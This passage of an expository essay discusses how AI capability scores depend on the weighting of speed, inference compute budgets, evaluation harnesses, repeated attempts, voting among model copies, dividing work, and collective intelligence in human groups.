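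But the same critique notes that the proponents still choose the weights and the rule for combining them, and nothing in the human model makes speed worth exactly a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that theirs is one of many possible weightings. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) draws on the same human model to score the generality of AI systems, but gives speed no weight. The combining rule matters too. A system with zero for speed and full marks in the other nine domains gets 90 per cent if the ten scores are averaged, but zero if they are multiplied. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against the simple average, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one domain usually impairs a person as a whole.

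A more basic objection is that the human model includes speed because of how it varies with other abilities across people, whereas a machine's speed can change with its hardware alone. If GPT-5 misses seven speed points only because it is slow, faster hardware could raise its total from 57 to 64 without improving any of its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors", and it is hard to see why they should treat its processor differently. The two models they tested also show no sign of the human pattern. GPT-4's total was 27 and GPT-5's was 57, but both scored 3 on speed.

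Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside it. Readers who think speed is irrelevant can then leave it out and rescale the other nine. This keeps GPT-4 at 27 per cent and raises GPT-5 from 57 to 60 per cent.

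## How do AI test scores depend on the computing allowed?

Researchers can let an AI model do more computation on each test problem without changing its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. This is close to doubling the speed of a person's brain and repeating the test, which nobody can do.

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, most of them shorter than a word. A model allowed more tokens can reason longer, check its work, run more code, and try another approach if one fails. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as moving some computing from training to use, and notes that a smaller model can sometimes beat a larger one this way.

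### A curve instead of a score

A model tested like this doesn't have a single score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines a curve,

G(B) = E[U(B)],

where B is the budget and U(B) is the score of the answer that the system gives when its total cost can't exceed B. E is the average over problems and over any randomness in how the system works. This is the comparison S(A; T, t, r) from the first section, with the system A and the tasks T held fixed while the resources r change.

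Two such curves can cross. In the fourth section, system B scored higher with a minute per problem, but system A scored higher with an hour.

A pure speed-up does nothing to the curve if the budget is in tokens. It helps only if a clock sets the budget.

Tokens are a convenient but imperfect unit. A large model needs more computing for each token than a small one, so the same token budget allows the large model more computing. Some testers count dollars instead, but prices also reflect what a company decides to charge.

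### o3 at two budgets

The best-known early example is from December 2024. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 did on 100 of these puzzles at two levels of computing. (ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, later revised the costs, using the price of a related model.)

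| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

About 172 times as much computing raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. Both levels used an average of about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing went into making more attempts rather than thinking for longer on each one. The next section covers repeated attempts.

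ARC Prize concluded that performance on unfamiliar tasks improves with more computing, but that giving GPT-4 more computing could not have produced these results. An earlier model, GPT-4o, had scored 5 per cent. At the time, a person would solve the puzzles for about $5 each.

Later models scored higher for far less money. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest reasoning setting, for $0.67 a puzzle, and 92.5 per cent at its highest, for $2.33. The 88.0 per cent score is slightly better than o3's expensive result, at about a 6,800th of the price. Cheaper hardware and lower prices may explain some of the saving, but its size suggests the newer model also uses its computing more efficiently.

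ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at both reasoning settings tested. The higher setting may have made no difference because the test left little room for improvement. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions that the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the higher setting raised Opus 5's score from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent.

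### Where scores keep rising

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the computing budget matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same. They did the study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI took five tests, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. A model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. It learned whether each answer was correct in only half the runs.

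The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that testers typically use to the largest in the study. I calculated the last column by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, since the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Test | Budget raised from | To | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
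| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, but the token budget grew by only 37 per cent. Relative to that increase, they rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when the tokens ran out. HealthBench scores did level off, and a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference to them. These are rough estimates, since the gains varied a lot between models and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

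Failed runs often stopped before using all the tokens they were allowed. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92 per cent of the unsuccessful runs stopped because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so more tokens would probably not have helped them much.

Extra tokens raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with feedback on whether an answer was right, and by 8.3 points without it. But this feedback is information, not computing, and people facing a hard question seldom have access to someone who already knows the answer.

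The method of scoring also affects the shape of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved from the first correct submission, even if the model later changed its mind, so their curves can't go down. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) was stricter, starting each run afresh and making the system use its whole budget. Most systems improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and a few were erratic or got worse from the start. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that limiting replies about images to 300 tokens generally lowered performance, but that longer replies on the RealWorldQA test didn't improve performance and sometimes lowered it.

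Added computing raises scores most steadily on hacking tests. In AISI's experiments, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. If each doubling adds 3 percentage points, for example, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the original budget.

A related AISI study gave seven models a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps to complete. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. But with the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A year and a half of better models therefore multiplied the result by nearly six, while ten times the tokens multiplied it by 1.6 at most. (A token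 from the newer model may take more or less computing than one from GPT-4o, so the two effects aren't perfectly separate.)

Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath results, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores generally kept rising. The newer models solved harder problems, and more consistently, but didn't always use fewer tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of what has changed from one model to the next.

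### When people overtake the machine

The tests so far mostly mark answers right or wrong. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 14 open-ended problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Four AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) had 100 million tokens for each session. The researchers compared the best solutions found at each budget and turned the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

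All four agents kept improving up to the largest budgets, but each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain than the one before. By the end, they were gaining less than the 400 points per tenfold increase they would have gained by repeatedly starting from scratch and keeping the best result. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then uses its tokens to refine it when it should reconsider.

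People showed the opposite pattern. In seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, the leading contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before. For one contest problem, the researchers plotted the progress of people and agents on the same time scale. The agents improved quickly and then leveled off. They were ahead after a few hours, but the ten best contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook them.

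The crossing is real for these contestants and agents, but the comparison may exaggerate how steadily a typical expert improves. The contestants come from the top of the final rankings, and people who finish at the top of a two-week contest are likely to be the ones who kept improving. The agents were not selected this way, and their ratings in the timed comparison stopped at 72 hours.

### Open problems at $300 each

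Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set a budget in dollars for a test of original mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their difficulty and importance. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

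OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, using $218 of computing on one and $247 on the other. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, generally with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. Those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run.

Every successful attempt on the three additional problems cost more than $300, ranging from $363 to $1,384, so the official limit would have cut them all off. This suggests that the budget was limiting Astra's score, but Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up and the number of attempts. Luck also played a part, since Astra solved one of the extra problems in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. It solved none of the other 63 problems in a total of 172 attempts.

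Some of the money also goes on writing the proof in Lean, which mathematicians don't usually have to do. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find the right idea but spend its $300 before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

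Some of the remaining problems could be solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, reports that by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions may have depended on a different model or method, so they don't show that a bigger budget would have been enough for Astra in the original test.

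### The same model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

The largest recent difference between two scores for one model had little to do with extra computing. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The games pause between moves, as Legg and Hutter's environments do, so thinking longer doesn't use up actions.

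In September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and decides what it can see of its earlier work. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history to make room. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a total cost for each reasoning setting:

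| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Added computing does not explain the rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, because the better run cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning setting than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

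Even within one column, a higher setting doesn't always mean more computing. The maximum setting was the cheapest with both harnesses, presumably because a player that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves to finish.

OpenAI had studied the effect of the harness in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the number of output tokens to about a sixth.

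The model didn't get much more memory. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens, which the company says is nearly the same amount for this kind of text. The important change was in what the memory contained. The method changed while the parameters stayed the same, so the improvement was in the model and harness together. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support its explanation.

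ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Neither is more correct than the other, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the Provider Adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

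### Measuring ability in human hours

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so some researchers use a measure called the time horizon, made popular by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, record which tasks the model completes, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

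Suppose, for example, that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person h hours is

P(h) = 1 ÷ (1 + h/4).

The AI succeeds on half the tasks that take a person four hours and on 80 per cent of those that take one hour, so its 50 per cent time horizon is four hours and its 80 per cent time horizon is one hour. It would also complete a fifth of the tasks that take a person 16 hours.

The hours in this measure are the time a task takes humans. A model that finishes a four-hour task in three minutes gets the same credit as one that takes three days, provided both can finish within the test's limits. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean the model worked for four hours, or that it could. The 50 per cent horizon closely resembles Thurstone's definition of ability, with human working time as the scale of difficulty. But Thurstone allowed infinite time, whereas a time horizon always comes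 from a test with a limited budget.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80 per cent horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster at the higher limit, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the past year.

A low token limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that, across hacking and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, though with a lot of variation. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model fails a task like this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that is poor evidence that the task is too hard for it.

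The limit was low because, according to AISI, models without it succeeded so often on the available tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon. The limit also made models comparable, but the resulting measure understated what they could do.

### What a single score leaves out

A published score usually comes from a single computing allowance, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether more computing would have raised it. If it would have, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The score also doesn't show what the result cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares commercial models, ranked GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, although Astra cost only about 40 per cent as much per task.

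A score alone also doesn't show why one model did better than another, which is a more serious omission for anyone who wants to know which is more intelligent. A higher score may come from a better model, a larger budget, more attempts or a harness that keeps the model's earlier work available to it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting scores over a wide range of budgets, describing the test conditions in full, and comparing models at matched budgets. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does some of this by plotting score against cost, and a line joins each model's results at different reasoning settings. The lines typically flatten at settings that allow more reasoning.

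Even with a full curve of scores against computing, readers must choose which part to use. The high end matters most to someone worried about what a government or a rich company could do with a model, while the low end is a better guide to what an ordinary user will get. If two models' curves cross between those points, each model is better for one of these purposes, and more testing won't make either one better for both.

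## Are many copies of a mind more intelligent than one?

Extra computing power raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by allowing more attempts at each puzzle. Making 1,024 attempts with one model is much like asking 1,024 copies of one mind, and it helped only because the attempts differed.

Suppose instead that a program has no randomness, and a thousand copies of it start in the same state and read the same question. They all go through the same steps and return the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the copies will all vote for it anyway. Extra copies protect against a faulty chip or a lapse of attention, but not against a mistake in the method.

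A group of copies needs some method of using the extra copies to answer a question better than one copy would. The copies could make varied attempts and have a checker pick the best, or they could vote, divide the work or exchange messages.

### Trying many times

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

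If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once. But the group will also produce about 98 wrong answers. If the problem is to find a proof, a program like Lean can pick out a correct one. If nobody can tell which answers are right and the group picks one at random, its chance of being right is again 2 per cent.

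Language models suit this method because they usually choose their words partly at random. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real software faults with automatic tests, one model solved 15.9 per cent with a single attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 per cent.

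The results were very different on mathematics problems with no automatic checker. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. The researchers then tried to pick the right answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to only 41.4 per cent of problems correct. Even with 10,000 attempts, it missed the right answer on more than half of the problems the model had solved at least once.

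Extra attempts also help less when problems vary in difficulty. If every software fault had a 15.9 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that, for each mathematics problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average improves much more slowly because a few problems have tiny chances of success. A problem with a 50 per cent chance is almost certain to be solved within ten attempts, while one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 still has a 37 per cent chance of being unsolved after 10,000. Some problems may have no chance of being solved. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, one family of models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems,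 even with 10,000 attempts at each.

An unreliable checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a weak programmer writes a correct program 10 per cent of the time and a faulty one that still passes the tests 5 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, one program will pass, but the chance that it is correct is only two in three. A better programmer who is right 80 per cent of the time at the first attempt is more reliable, however many attempts the weak one makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. Weaker models' passing programs were more often faulty, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts of their own. When the researchers applied a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below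 ten, even if computing was free.

### Taking a vote

Voting needs no checker. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more than half the time. For 101 judges who choose between two answers, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*),

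where the sum runs from *k* = 51 to 101 and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the judges lean towards.

Copies of a single model lean the same way on the same question, so the average accuracy of one copy doesn't determine what a vote will achieve. These three models all score 60 per cent alone:

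| Chance that one copy is right | One copy | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 98% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 50% |

Voting lowers the last model's score. It removes its occasional mistakes on the easier half, but also its occasional right answers on the harder half.

There is a simple formula for how much shared error costs. If the errors of *N* judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgments is only as good as averaging

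*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred judges are worth about nine, and no number of judges is worth more than ten.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 fairly small models in groups of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34 to 54 per cent, but voting captured almost none of that gain. On rough numerical estimates, averaging the copies' answers reduced the error by only about 6 per cent. About 87 per cent of the models' squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared, which averaging cannot remove. In Francis Galton's example, by contrast, the median guess of a crowd at a fair came within 0.8 per cent of the weight of an ox, because people's errors largely cancelled out.

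When the copies could read one another's answers and revise their own, groups of five raised their score on the school problems from 34 to 62 per cent. Discussion may not account for all of this gain, which was the same with one other copy as with 29. The instructions had also told the copies to answer before explaining, so most of them could first reason about a problem only when they revised. A single copy given five times as many tokens gained 12 points.

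Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors, though letting weaker models outvote the best one probably also contributed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate.

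### Many short attempts or one long one

A hundred copies use a hundred times as much computation as one, so a fair comparison lets the single copy use the same total to think for longer. The outcome then depends on whether the mistakes that the mind would make however long it thought are a bigger problem than the mistakes that the copies share, which they can't remove by voting.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) turns this into a theorem and illustrates it with an invented example. One short attempt fails 16 per cent of the time, and a single agent that thinks indefinitely still fails 8 per cent of the time. If the short attempts have a correlation of 0.2, a vote among many of them fails about 3 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the vote's failure rate stays just above 8 per cent, so the long attempt is slightly more reliable.

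Evidence from real models is mixed in the way this predicts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts beat a series in which the model sees its earlier answers. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that seeing those answers makes the model explore less. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget between several attempts worked best on medical conversations and expert questions, and worst on tasks like software engineering, where a model builds on its earlier work and a new attempt presumably has to start again.

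### Dividing the work

So far every copy has worked on the whole problem. If the copies share it out instead, the limit comes from the parts that they can't share. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. If *N* workers can divide a fraction *p* of a job between them but must do the rest in sequence, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

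Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, of which 90 are divisible. Ten workers need 10 + 9 = 19 hours, a hundred need 10.9 and a thousand need 10.09. However many workers join, the job still takes more than 10 hours, so the speed-up never reaches tenfold. One worker who is ten times as fast finishes in exactly 10 hours, ahead of any number of ordinary workers. (The formula is the same as the one for correlated judges, with the indivisible share of the work in place of the correlation. A hundred workers are worth about nine here too.)

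Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs, and that often only the divisible part grows. In the same 100 hours, a hundred workers could do the 10 hours of indivisible work and then 9,000 hours' worth of divisible work, which would take one worker more than a year working around the clock.

Neither calculation includes the time that workers spend talking to one another. Ten workers can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), AI agents building applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared groups with a single agent, holding computing equal. The groups' results ranged from 81 per cent better, on a financial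 task that could be divided, to 70 per cent worse, on a planning task whose steps had to follow in order.

Some problems may have almost no part that can be divided among copies. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeat the process with that remainder. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without the factors of the large number. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion of these steps and was meant to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot finished it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer, and a thousand more computers like it would have saved him little time.

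One computer can efficiently solve any of a large class of problems called P-complete, such as working out the output of a big logic circuit, but adding processors probably wouldn't make the work dramatically faster. Nobody has proved this. However, a fast parallel method for one of these problems would give a fast parallel method for all of them, and decades of work haven't produced one.

### A member chosen by lottery

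A group might also hand each problem to a single member. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, studied what happens if it chooses that member at random. They took the idea from ancient Athens, which filled public offices by lottery. Their mixed agent draws one member before each encounter with an environment and behaves like that member throughout. Its universal intelligence is the weighted average

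Υ(mixture) = *w*₁Υ(π₁) + … + *w*ₙΥ(πₙ),

where *w*₁ is the chance of drawing the first member, and so on. If two agents score 0.2 and 0.6, tossing a coin between them scores 0.4. If all the members are copies, the mixture scores the same as any of them.

That much is unsurprising. The hard part was building such a mixture within Legg and Hutter's framework, where an agent has no private memory to store the result of the draw. Instead, the mixture calculates how likely each member would have been to take the mixture's past actions, and weights the members accordingly when it chooses the next action.

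Alexander and colleagues value the result because it rules out bad surprises, such as two agents' weaknesses compounding each other. It also means that a lottery can never beat its best member. But the result applies only to lotteries. Suppose one agent earns the full reward at chess and nothing at Go, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss earns half the reward on average at either game, while a group that recognised the game and used the right agent would earn all of it.

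### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for variety within a group in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated solvers searching for high values on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three numbers, such as 3, 7 and 10. It looked that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its numbers led to one. In a team, the next solver continued from there, until no solver could find a higher value.

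A team of ten solvers picked at random tended to beat a team of the ten best individual solvers by about two points out of 100. The best solvers had similar numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They assume that no solver makes a position worse, that none always reaches the best position, and that for every position short of the best, some solver can improve on it. They draw solvers from a pool in which the same type can appear many times. If the pool is large enough, the team of top performers consists entirely of copies of the best solver, so it gets stuck wherever that solver does. A large enough random team has, for each place where a solver could get stuck, at least one member who can continue.

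The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this argument in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in the theorem as stated and argued that the corrected version is trivial, because its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. She also argued that the simulation shows that randomness is useful in a search, which was already well known, but shows little about diversity. Daniel Singer defended the original explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). The same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that the simulation's result depends on how random the values are. If neighbouring positions have similar values, a team of the best solvers can outperform a diverse one.

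Thompson is right that the theorem can't support broad claims about hiring or democracy. But its trivial core is what matters for copies, because ten copies of the best solver do no better than one. The theorem's assumption that someone can always make the next improvement is much harder to accept. When no one can, a diverse crowd gets stuck just as a crowd of copies would.

### One fast mind against a group

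*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. The argument for this is strong if "comparable" means that both take the same total number of steps. A mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a person can do an hour's work in the role of each of a hundred people, one after another, and finish within one hour of outside time. It needs enough memory for a hundred sets of notes and a little time to switch between them. But a hundred ordinary people can't finish a hundred hours of reasoning in one hour if each hour of reasoning builds on the last.

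The post itself raises the counterexample that members of a group may have different knowledge and different approaches. It replies that a single fast mind could also vary its approach between attempts. That is easy for a program, because an operator can restore it to an earlier state before each attempt. A person who has spent a month on one idea can't simply forget it, and may keep returning to it. A fast mind that has never studied chemistry also can't do the work of the group's chemist until it has learned some. The claim therefore holds if the fast mind has the group's whole range of knowledge and can start afresh on each attempt. Otherwise, the group may do better.

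### The members or the group

Hutter considers a virtual world that uses all its extra computing to add inhabitants. No individual gets faster, and since each has only limited computing, each individual's intelligence stays limited even if their methods improve. The society may still produce more inventions per year. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is possible, but not guaranteed, if we regard the whole society as one organism. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that this continues as a colony grows without limit, and he sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

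Corporations are the most familiar case. An introductory article on AISafety.info notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person could do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. AISafety.info also suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, although Einstein did. This is untested, and physicists differ from one another in ways that copies do not, but Amdahl's law gives some reason to agree. If the theory needed a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last, most of the physicists would have had to wait while a few worked on the next step.

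Organisations can also be slow to think. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else. Any intelligence the company adds is in its procedures, which may have taken months or years to develop.

A corporation can be more intelligent than its employees without any of them becoming more intelligent by joining. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the company can count as an agent with its own score, while the employees' scores stay the same.

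Whether the group deserves the credit depends on how it succeeds. One copy could have made all hundred attempts at the proof itself, starting afresh each time and taking a hundred times as long. The extra copies therefore only saved time, and anyone who denies that a faster mind is more intelligent should also deny that these copies made the group more intelligent. The checker does more than save time. If a coin toss replaces it, the group's chance of presenting a correct proof falls from 87 per cent to about 2 per cent, although every copy is as good at mathematics as before.

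## What happens when the intelligence of groups is measured?

A group's success can depend on its checker as well as its members, so a test of a group measures more than the members' ability. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to find out how much a group's score depends on who the members are, how many there are and how they work together.

### A common factor in human groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have anything like *g*, the general factor in individual test scores. They put 699 people into 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The second study used 152 groups of two to five. The tasks included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

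Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study. It was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, with a correlation of about 0.15 with their average score on an individual test and about 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if everyone got a similar share of the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions.

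The factor ranks groups against one another, so a group with a high *c* could still do worse than its cleverest member working alone. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) describes a study that came closer to testing whether groups do better than their own members. In it, small groups of people recruited online did better on IQ tests than 99 per cent of the population. But the study still compared each group with people in general, who may have been less able than the group's best member.

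Two papers in 2017 challenged the idea that a common factor underlies how well groups perform. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published results and argued that such a factor explained little of how groups did on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups who made no effort would do badly at everything, which could make a common factor appear where there was none. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people. They found that the members' own IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that neither the number of women nor how evenly members shared the conversation had the predicted effect.

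Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. With so many groups, the factor is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample's size doesn't resolve the objection about effort, since a large sample would include lazy groups too. Bates and Gupta's result is also still hard to reconcile with the other findings, and the safest reading is probably that individual ability matters more than the first study suggested.

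This evidence is mostly correlational. A group may share the conversation evenly because its members are equally able, in which case making another group take turns might achieve nothing. A controlled test would give the same people the same tasks under different rules, but they would remember the answers. With programs, an experimenter can avoid this problem by resetting them.

### Simulated groups

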